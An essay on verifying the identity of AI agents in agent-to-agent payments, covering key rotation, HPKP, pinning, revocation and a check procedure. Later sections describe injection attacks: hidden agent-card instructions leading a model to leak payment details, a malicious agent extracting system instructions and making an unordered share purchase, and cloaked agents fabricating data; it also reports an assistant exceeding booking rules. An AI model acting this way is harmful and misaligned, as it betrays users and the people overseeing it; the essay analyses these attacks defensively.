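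Many GitHub users faced this problem in March 2023. GitHub discovered that the private half of one of its SSH keys had briefly been visible in a public repository, and it replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on March 24 (GitHub, *We updated our RSA SSH host key*, 2023). Users whose computers had stored the old key then saw SSH's warning about possible eavesdropping. On a Perl developers' mailing list, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or this was "a genuine man-in-middle attack". Mottram (2023), in *Re*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement.

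GitHub published the new key's fingerprint on its website, which uses different keys. It could not use the old key to authenticate the new one, because anyone who had copied the old key could have authenticated a false key the same way. Automated jobs had no user present to confirm the new key, and GitHub warned that some would fail until it updated a component they used. Users whose jobs specified an exact version of that component had to update it themselves.

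### HTTP Public Key Pinning

Web browsers have already tried pinning on a large scale. Hundreds of certificate authorities can each issue a certificate for any website, as Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) explains, so a mistake at one of them can endanger any site. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), which Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, defined, let a site tell browsers which keys to accept. The site sent a header like this with its pages:

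```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=2592000;
    pin-sha256="q7Xd...4mE=";
    pin-sha256="Rb2k...9hA="
```

Each pin is the fingerprint of a public key, and max-age is the number of seconds the browser should remember the pins, here 30 days. The browser did the following:

1. On the first visit, it ran only the ordinary certificate check.
2. It stored the pins if at least one matched a key in the server's certificate chain and at least one did not.
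3. On later visits, it closed the connection unless a key in the chain matched a stored pin. The user could not override this.
4. After each successful visit, it replaced the stored pins with those in the latest header.

The pin that matches nothing in the chain is the backup. It belongs to a second key pair, which the owner keeps offline. If the owner loses the main key, they can switch to the backup key and browsers will still accept the site. But a browser can't check that anyone holds the backup key, so Evans and colleagues advise owners to practise the switch.

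*Smashing Magazine*, a website for web designers, locked out most of its visitors from October 21 to 25, 2016. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* explains how. The magazine's HPKP header had three pins and a max-age of one year. When its certificate was about to expire, the magazine created a new key, replaced one of the pins with the new key's fingerprint, and installed the new certificate and header together. Returning visitors' browsers compared the new certificate with the old pins, found no match, and closed the connection before they could read the new header. The magazine couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired. But its web host had kept a copy of the old key, according to The SSL Store's *Industry Experts Agree*, and a certificate authority can issue a new certificate for an old key.

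A site can avoid this by adding the new key's pin one full max-age before it starts using the key, while keeping the old pin. By the time of the switch, browsers that have visited since the new pin was added will have it. Other browsers' pins will have expired, so they will run only the ordinary check. With a max-age of one year, *Smashing Magazine* would have had to add the pin a year ahead. Evans and colleagues suggest a maximum of around 60 days, although a shorter period gives less protection to people who visit rarely.

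An attacker could also use HPKP to lock visitors out of a site deliberately. Helme's *I'm giving up on HPKP* describes an intruder who takes over a site and sends visitors a header with the intruder's own pins. Once the owner regains control, those visitors' browsers reject the site until the pins expire, and the intruder can demand a ransom for the key. Even sites that had never used HPKP were at risk. Palmer (2017) knew of no confirmed or rumoured case of this attack when writing *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*.

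Few sites took the risk of using HPKP. Helme found it on 375 of the million most popular sites in August 2016. *Secure websites shun HTTP Public Key Pinning*, an article on a March 2016 Netcraft survey, reports that a third of the policies in use were broken. Palmer, one of the standard's three authors, proposed removing it from Chrome. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* records the removal, which took effect in January 2019. Keeler (2019) called HPKP "too dangerous to use" in *intent to unship*, the November announcement that Firefox would remove it too.

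Palmer instead recommended Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can spot certificates they never requested. Keeler recommended CAA records, which domain owners use to list in DNS the authorities that may issue certificates for their domains. Neither does quite what HPKP did. People who replied to Palmer objected that a log reveals a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and that nobody may be watching the logs for a small site. A CAA record works only if the authority obeys it.

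### What applies to agents

Norden Freight should give customers its new key before switching to it, because a client that rejects the connection can't receive the key that way. Customers also shouldn't let the payment server change the pins they hold for it without a separate check. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the server for an hour could lock customers out of the real server for months.

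Other problems with HPKP arose because websites had millions of anonymous visitors, and a site's owner couldn't contact a browser that had an old pin. Norden Freight can write to its customers' administrators weeks before it changes a key, and an administrator can correct a wrong pin within minutes.

Google had a similar advantage with the pins it built into Chrome for its own websites, because it controlled both the browser and the sites and could update them together. Qualys credits these pins with uncovering many fraudulent certificates, but maintaining them was slow manual work. A company that runs both the orchestrator and the other agent is in Google's position. An agent that takes tasks from any orchestrator that finds it is in a position closer to that of *Smashing Magazine*.

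### Ways to change a key

The simplest way to change keys is to sign the card with both the old and new keys for a while. AG2's client accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so customers with either key can keep working. IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), the April draft of the Agent Name Service, uses a similar overlap for the registration authority's own keys and gives each new key a start date.

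Even when an operator signs with both keys, somebody has to add the new key to each client's settings before the overlap ends. A client that has only the old key treats the new signature as coming from an unknown key, and the old signature doesn't cover the new one because A2A leaves the signatures field out of the signed bytes. Bernstein, an A2A implementation, keeps the old key in its published key set for 24 hours by default. That may be enough for clients that download keys automatically, but it is too short if an administrator has to act. Tulpa's *Key Rotation*, from a small agent project, recommends an overlap of at least seven days.

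Norden Freight can also use its old key to sign a statement that names the new one. A client that has pinned the old key can verify the statement and update its pin without help. If the company has changed its key several times, the client verifies each statement in turn, from its pinned key to the current one, so the company has to keep the old statements available. This method fails if the company has lost the old key. It is dangerous if someone has stolen the key, because the thief can sign a statement naming a key of their own. A client that receives both the company's statement and the thief's can't tell which is genuine.

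Alternatively, customers can pin a longer-lived issuer and accept any key it certifies. Evans and colleagues describe this as a compromise between precision and flexibility. Pinning a public certificate authority would not stop an intruder who had broken into Norden Freight's DNS, because the intruder could get a certificate from the same authority. An issuer that the company runs itself, such as a SPIRE server, avoids this problem, but its root key will also have to change eventually.

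Such an issuer can replace the agents' keys every hour, but the agents stop working if it is down for longer than their certificates last.

### A client that misses the overlap

Suppose Norden Freight replaces its card-signing key while a garden shop's orchestrator is switched off for the winter:

| Date | Norden Freight | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2026 | Signs its card with key 1 | Pins key 1 |
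| December 20 | Signs with key 1 | Makes its last call and switches the orchestrator off |
| January 11, 2027 | Publishes a statement, signed with key 1, that names key 2, and starts signing with both keys | Off |
| February 10 | Stops signing with key 1 | Off |
| February 20 | A thief copies key 1 from an old backup | Off |
| March 1 | Signs with key 2 | Switches the orchestrator on and fetches a card |

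What happens on March 1 depends on how the shop checks the card and who supplies it:

| What the shop relies on | Genuine card | Thief's card, signed with key 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key 1 only | Rejects | Accepts |
| Key 1 and the signed statement | Accepts after updating its pin | Accepts if the thief withholds the statement |
| The issuer's root key, with one-year certificates | Accepts | Accepts unless the shop learns of a revocation |
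| The issuer's root key, with one-hour certificates | Accepts | Rejects |

In the first row, the out-of-date pin makes the shop reject the real company and accept the thief.

An expiry date on the pin would help. If the shop's pin had expired 60 days after its last successful call, on February 18, the orchestrator could have refused both cards until an administrator confirmed the key. HPKP browsers fell back on the ordinary certificate check when a pin expired, but it is safer to stop when the agent receives bank card details.

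### Why AID publishes only the current key

AID, which publishes an agent's key in DNS, has no procedure for changing keys. Norden Freight can't publish its old and new keys side by side, because clients reject a domain with two aid2 records.

A new key in the record shows only that whoever controls the domain's DNS published it, not that the holder of the old key approved the change. Agent Community write in the specification, "If the key changes, the key changed." A client that remembers the old key decides for itself whether to warn, stop or accept the new one.

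Agent Community's *AID v2 Design Notes* (2026) explain why version 2 doesn't allow two keys. Allowing them would require rules for records that disagree about the endpoint, for updates that have reached only some DNS servers, and for which keys a client should remember. It also wouldn't help a company whose key was lost or stolen. Version 2 also dropped the label that version 1 gave each key, because the label suggested that AID had a mechanism for changing keys when it didn't. Clients now derive an identifier from the key itself. Agent Community may later design a separate key directory, with start and end dates for each key.

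The choice seems reasonable, because an intruder who controls the DNS could add a second key as easily as replace the first. The drawbacks depend on whether clients remember keys. A client that doesn't remember them picks up the new key when its cached record expires, within 15 minutes if the company follows AID's advice. Until then, the server can support both keys by keeping both private keys, since each client's challenge specifies the key it expects.

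A client that stores an endpoint's key can't distinguish a routine key change from a break-in. If Norden Freight has 500 customers with strict settings, up to 500 orchestrators will stop after each change until somebody approves the new key. The company should tell customers the new fingerprint in advance through another channel, such as the contact named in the contract.

### Revoking a stolen key

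Revoking a key means telling clients to stop accepting it before its planned end date. Replacing the key on the server doesn't revoke the old one. After GitHub switched to its new key, a client that still had the old one showed a warning when it connected to the real GitHub, but it would show no warning if it connected to an impostor who had copied the old key, because the fingerprint would match.

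How quickly a revocation reaches a client depends on where the client gets its keys:

| Source of the key | What the owner does | When clients stop accepting the key |
|---|---|---|
| A pin in the client's settings | Contacts every customer | When each administrator deletes it |
| A published key set | Removes the key | When the client's cached copy expires |
| An AID record | Replaces the key | Within 15 minutes at the recommended settings, if the client accepts the change |
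| A certificate | Asks the issuer to revoke it | When the client next gets the issuer's list of revoked certificates, or asks about this one |
| A one-hour certificate | Stops renewing it | Within an hour |

The IETF's April draft requires the private certificate authority to show a revocation in its status service in under five minutes, but a client that never checks the service will not learn of the revocation.

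The rule that one valid signature is enough also keeps a stolen key useful. Suppose Norden Freight signs its card with both keys and a thief has the old one. The thief can sign a forged card with that key alone, and any client that still accepts the old key will accept the card. A client remains at risk until it stops accepting the old key, even if the company stopped using it long ago.

Requiring both signatures would make theft harder but losing a key more damaging. If a thief obtains each key with probability *p*, independently of the other, a client that accepts either signature is exposed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and a client that requires both is exposed with probability *p*². For *p* = 1%, these are about 2% and 0.01%. If the company loses each key with the same probability, also independently, the client that requires both has about a 2% chance of being locked out, compared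 with 0.01% for the client that accepts either.

*A2A Trust* (2026), Trujillo's IETF draft on agents that create other agents, takes the stricter approach for agents' templates, requiring clients to refuse any template whose two signatures come from the same key.

In the April draft, a key's old signatures remain valid after it expires but not after its owner revokes it. Tulpa, by contrast, allows clients to accept documents signed before the revocation. This is safe only if someone other than the signer recorded the signing date, for example in a transparency log, because a thief who has the key can put any date on a document.

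### When the status service does not answer

A client that checks for revocation must decide what to do when it gets no answer. If it continues, a thief who can block its requests to the status service will still receive the task. If it stops, an outage at that service halts every payment. The April draft's target for the registration authority is 99.9% uptime, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year.

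The certificate and DNS checks that the draft allows as a fallback may not detect someone who has stolen the server's private key. The thief's server can present the genuine certificate, whose fingerprint matches the one in DNS until the company changes the record.

A log receipt supplied by the agent can't rule out a later revocation. It proves only that the registration entered the log, and it remains valid after a revocation is added.

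To learn about revocations, the client needs a recent signed statement of the registration's status. If it accepted statements up to an hour old, for example, payments would continue through a short outage, and a thief could use a stolen key for at most an hour after the revocation. For payments, that is a better compromise than ignoring a failed status check.

### Recovering from a lost key

A company that has lost its key can't use it to approve a new one, so it has to set up another way to approve one in advance. Norden Freight could put two fingerprints in its contracts, one for the key in use and one for a backup key in a safe. It should store the backup away from the key in use, so that a single break-in or fire doesn't affect both. Evans and colleagues warn that someone who steals the backup key can impersonate the site undetected, since clients already accept that key.

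An agent whose name contains its key, as with aip:key, can't recover the name, so every partner has to learn a new one.

Without a backup key, the company has to use email, phone or a support desk to persuade its customers to pin a new key, and an attacker can try the same. If a customer checks the signature on every card but replaces the pin whenever it receives an email requesting the change, an attacker only needs to forge an email. Keys in DNS have a similar weakness, because someone who persuades the registrar's support staff to reset the account password can replace Norden Freight's AID key without breaking any cryptography.

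People are also tempted to simply delete the stored GitHub key, which Mitchell noted would make the warning go away. But the computer then has no earlier key to compare with the next one it receives, and a user who accepts that key without checking it could be accepting an impostor's. GitHub offered a safer command that deleted the old key and downloaded the new ones from its website over HTTPS, so the website's certificate showed that they came from GitHub.

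Norden Freight's customers could treat a new key like a new bank account number. The customer's administrator calls a number already on file, and a second person approves the change. The customer then holds payments for a day or two and notifies Norden Freight's other contacts. The delay is inconvenient when the request is genuine, but it gives Norden Freight a chance to object to a fraudulent one.

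## A complete check, tested against each attacker

An orchestrator can combine these mechanisms into one procedure, and the order of the steps affects what an attacker can do. Suppose the shop's manager asks the orchestrator to pay an invoice from Norden Freight. The administrator has already copied four items from the supply contract into the shop's settings: the payment endpoint, the fingerprint of that server's HTTPS key, the public key that verifies the signature on Norden Freight's Agent Card, and the address of the company's login service.

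### The procedure

Ordinary code runs these steps, so the orchestrator's language model can't skip one:

1. Take the supplier's name from the manager's request or the shop's supplier list, never from a card. If the name has no record, stop and ask a person.
2. Look up the supplier's keys and permitted addresses in that record.
3. Connect to the permitted endpoint and require proof of possession of the recorded server key. Send no part of the task yet.
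4. Download the Agent Card, with a limit on its size, and verify it under the recorded signing key. Reject an unsigned card.
5. Stop unless the record contains every address in the card that the client will use, including the login service.
6. Validate the card against the schema.
7. Inspect the card's text for manipulation, and only then let the orchestrator's model read it.
8. Send only the data this task needs, with permissions that cover only this task.

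A company with too many suppliers to pin can store a trust anchor instead, such as a registry's key or a partner's root key, and use it in step 2 to get the agent's current key and endpoint. If the card lists a second permitted endpoint, the client has to go back to step 3 before using it, because it has tested only the first server.

The software should repeat the identity and permission checks for every task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes a customer support system that relies on earlier permission decisions. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account functions that should have required a new check.

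### What goes wrong in a different order

Some changes to the order are harmless. The client can validate the schema before verifying the signature, since neither step sends out data or shows the card to a model. Validating first may also protect the signature code from malformed input.

The client can't take back anything confidential it sends before step 3. If the orchestrator sends the invoice with its first request, an impostor has the invoice by the time the key check fails. Sending a login token is worse, because the impostor can keep using it. As NIST points out, static API keys and bearer tokens work for anyone who gets hold of them.

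The most serious mistake is to let the model read cards before checking who published them. Keysight demonstrated this in March 2026 with a simulated hotel booking. The host agent downloaded and stored the cards of remote agents before any user made a request. When a user asked for a booking and supplied payment card details, the host gave its model the request, all the stored agent cards and a list of available tools. One agent card contained hidden instructions, so the model first sent the booking details to an attacker's address, using an ordinary tool for web requests, and then passed the task to the booking agent as usual.

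Keysight gives no success rate, and it sells a product that simulates the attack, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. But the attack exposes a gap in any system that checks identity only when it hands over a task. The model leaked the data through a different tool before the handover, so the host could have pinned the booking agent's key and found nothing wrong. The malicious card doesn't have to belong to the agent that gets the task, because the model reads all the cards together.

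If the host runs the steps in the right order, a stranger's agent card never reaches a model that has the user's data. A known supplier could still put malicious instructions in its agent card, so the host should also restrict the model's other tools. For example, while the user's bank card details are in the model's context, the host could block web requests to any address outside the supplier's record.

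This order makes it harder to find new suppliers, since an orchestrator looking for an unfamiliar carrier has to read strangers' cards. The orchestrator can give that job to a separate model with no tools or private data, as SECCARD does with its judge. That model can produce a shortlist, and a person can then decide which companies to add to the supplier list.

### The payment agent against six attackers

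The owner of the lookalike domain fails at the start, because the shop's record for Norden Freight doesn't contain norden-freight.example. A search may return that address, but the client never connects to it. The attacker's best remaining option is to persuade somebody at the shop to add the domain as a supplier. If that works, every later step will pass. Criminals already try to get companies to change suppliers' bank details this way, and the same precautions apply.

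A false registry entry has no effect here because the shop took its keys from a contract. If the shop had used the registry in step 2, the attacker's key and endpoint would have passed every later identity check.

An intruder on Norden Freight's web host can edit the card but can't sign the new version, so the client rejects it at step 4. If the intruder puts back an old card with a genuine signature, step 5 rejects any address the company has since abandoned, provided the administrator has removed it from the record. The intruder can still delete the card and stop payments, but this doesn't expose the bank card details.

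Step 3 stops an intruder who controls the domain's DNS, even one who relays messages to the real server, because the intruder's certificate contains a different key from the one on record.

A thief with only the card-signing key can forge a card that passes step 4, but step 5 limits the card to addresses already in the record. The thief could still put instructions for the model in the description, and step 7 may not catch them. A thief who has the payment server's key and can also redirect its traffic passes every identity check. Until the shop removes that key, only the limits in step 8 reduce the loss.

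The malicious provider passes the first six steps because its identity is correct. Inspection may catch manipulative text in its card, and narrow permissions limit what it can take, but neither prevents it from misusing the data the task requires.

These outcomes follow from how the steps work. They don't come from an experiment on the whole procedure.

### Each mechanism on its own

The next two tables show what each mechanism does on its own. In both, the orchestrator found the agent through a search, and the client always runs the check and stops if it fails. The advance pin covers both the server's key and the card-signing key. For workload identity, the client has the expected name and root key in its settings. "Yes" means the mechanism stops the attacker. Two verdicts, marked "measured", have experimental support, and the others come from reasoning.

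| Mechanism | Lookalike domain | False registry entry | Intruder on the web host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | No: a forged card can be valid (measured) | No: the attacker's card can be valid | No: an edited card can still be valid |
| Signature with a key from the card | No: the attacker signs with a new key | No: the entry leads to the attacker's card and key | No: the intruder replaces the key and signature |
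| Advance pin | Yes: the attacker lacks the pinned keys | Yes: the client doesn't use the registry's key | Yes, unless the intruder can also use the signing key |
| First-use pin | Partly: protects later calls if the client files keys by company name | Partly: protects clients that already have the real key | Partly: protects clients that stored the signing key before the break-in |
| Key in DNS | No: the attacker publishes a key for the lookalike | Partly: works if the client already knows the real domain | Yes, if the client takes the endpoint from DNS and doesn't use the web fallback |
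| Registry with log | No: the attacker can register the lookalike honestly | Partly: the log exposes the entry if someone is watching | Partly: the intruder may pass a web-based domain check and register a new key |
| Workload identity | Yes: the attacker has no certificate under the expected root | Yes: the client got the root key elsewhere | Partly: fails if clients download root keys from that host |

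| Mechanism | Intruder in DNS | Thief of a private key | Malicious provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | No: the card need not change | No: a schema doesn't test who holds a key | No: the provider's card is valid (measured) |
| Signature with a key from the card | No: the intruder can serve a new card and key | No: a forger doesn't even need the stolen key | No: the signature is genuine |
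| Advance pin | Yes: the intruder's server has another key | No: the stolen key matches until the client deletes the pin | No: the provider holds the pinned key |
| First-use pin | Partly: protects clients that stored the server's key earlier | No: the stolen key matches the stored one | No: the provider's key hasn't changed |
| Key in DNS | Partly: only clients that remember the old key notice a change | Partly: works once the owner replaces the key | No: the provider controls the domain |
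| Registry with log | Partly: the intruder can register a new key, but the log records it | Partly: works after revocation, if the client checks | No: the registry entry is true |
| Workload identity | Partly: fails if clients download root keys over ordinary HTTPS | Partly: an agent's key soon expires, but a root key lasts longer | No: the platform doesn't judge the program's conduct |

The evidence for the lookalike verdict comes from Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who checked by hand that all 260 of their synthetic manipulated cards followed the schema, including the 15 with a redirected address. This shows that such forgeries can pass, but not how often real attackers produce valid cards. The other measured verdict rests on the capability cloaking experiment described below.

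The spoofing test by Li and colleagues didn't use any of these mechanisms, and Prakash's wrong-key test used tokens rather than Agent Cards, so neither counts as a measurement here.

No mechanism fully protects against an attacker who has stolen the key, so how quickly the owner can revoke the key matters more than how carefully the client first checked it.

### What a correct identity leaves open

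An agent can prove its identity and still do something other than what its card describes. Li and colleagues call one version of this "capability cloaking". If *D* is the set of abilities declared in the card and *A* is the set that the agent's software has, cloaking means that *A* contains something missing from *D*. The attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because the agent is registered under its own valid card.

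They tested this on a system built from A2A's official samples, with a host agent and three remote agents that all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They placed one cloaked agent in the system, gave it ordinary tasks and compared the scores with those of an unmodified system. The attack counted as a success if the system remained unaware of the cloaked agent, and it succeeded every time:

| Field | Attack success | Task score before | Task score after | Relative fall |
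|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 100% | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 100% | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 100% | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

The cloaked agent's published instructions were to invent all its data, inflate every number by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and add a banner stating that the data was fabricated. The samples are demonstration software, so the 100% result probably reflects a missing check more than a failed one. A stronger model might well notice the banner, but a real attacker would leave it out.

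The lower scores are also roughly what a system with one useless agent would get. If a third of the tasks had gone to the cloaked agent and scored zero, the average would have fallen by a third. The scores therefore show that nothing in the system made up for the bad answers, but they show little about how much harm a careful attacker could do.

Li and colleagues recommend cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its capabilities, and checking at run time whether the agent behaves as its card describes. A signature on the list of capabilities would show who made the claim, which is useful in a dispute, but the list could still be false. The run-time check is more promising for actions the orchestrator can observe, but it can't detect whether Norden Freight's agent keeps a copy of the bank card details.

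A genuine provider can also attack during the conversation, after the client has finished with the card. The security company Palo Alto Networks built a financial assistant that sent a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant asked a series of extra questions, and the financial assistant revealed its system instructions and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. In an ordinary chat interface, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

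Palo Alto Networks recommends signed cards to guard against impersonation, but notes that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. For sensitive actions, it recommends asking the user through a separate channel that the model can't influence. The company hadn't seen the attack outside its own tests.

### Is identity the wrong priority?

Since a correctly identified agent can still do harm, some writers think current work on identity misses the main problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now being built for AI agents will let a website identify its visitors but not determine whether to admit them. Flanagan similarly writes that knowing which software made a request is of very little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. Flanagan also worries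 about privacy, because shared identifiers could let services link a person's job search, medical needs and travel.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate treated this as unintended behaviour. Better proof of the assistant's identity would not have made its actions acceptable.

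These arguments mostly concern agents that call a service, whereas the shop is choosing where to send a payment. The manager gave permission to pay one particular company, so an honest, well-behaved agent that belongs to somebody else is still the wrong recipient. The privacy objection is also weaker here, since a company that takes payments normally has to tell its customers who it is.

The case for identity is that other controls depend on it. NIST argues that accountability requires verifying both who is acting and what they may do, so agents need their own identifiers and credentials. Its post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), draws on public comments on its February concept paper, which received more than 600 formal responses. The Australian guidance, issued by six agencies, states that "identity is every bit as important as privilege".

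Blocking is the clearest example. If Norden Freight's agent starts to overcharge, the shop can delete its record, and the agent can't return under another name unless someone approves it. A shop that accepts any agent with a valid certificate can only block the domain, and the provider can cheaply register another. The agencies recommend refusing any agent or key not in a trusted registry, which avoids this problem.

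Despite these doubts, Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. A signed card helps because the shop can later show what the holder of Norden Freight's key approved. An HTTPS connection doesn't leave similar evidence, since the server signs data exchanged at the start of the connection but not the messages that follow.

Narrow permissions are the best argument for putting identity second, but they still depend on someone checking identity. Suppose the shop pays with a single-use card number that only Norden Freight can charge, up to the amount of the invoice. An impostor who receives the number can do little with it, even if the shop never checked the endpoint. But the payment network has to know which merchant is Norden Freight, so it does the identity check instead of the shop. The impostor can also read the invoice.

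Giving an agent an identity without narrowing its permissions can even make an attack harder to notice. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's real identity.

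Agent Community describes identity as "necessary, not sufficient", which seems right for a payment agent. Identity is also the easier problem for the shop to solve, because five supplier records and some ordinary code stop most impostors, while nobody can reliably predict how another company's agent will behave.

The agencies would go further and limit AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the payment agent. A shop that uses one anyway should cap each payment and have a person approve the large ones.
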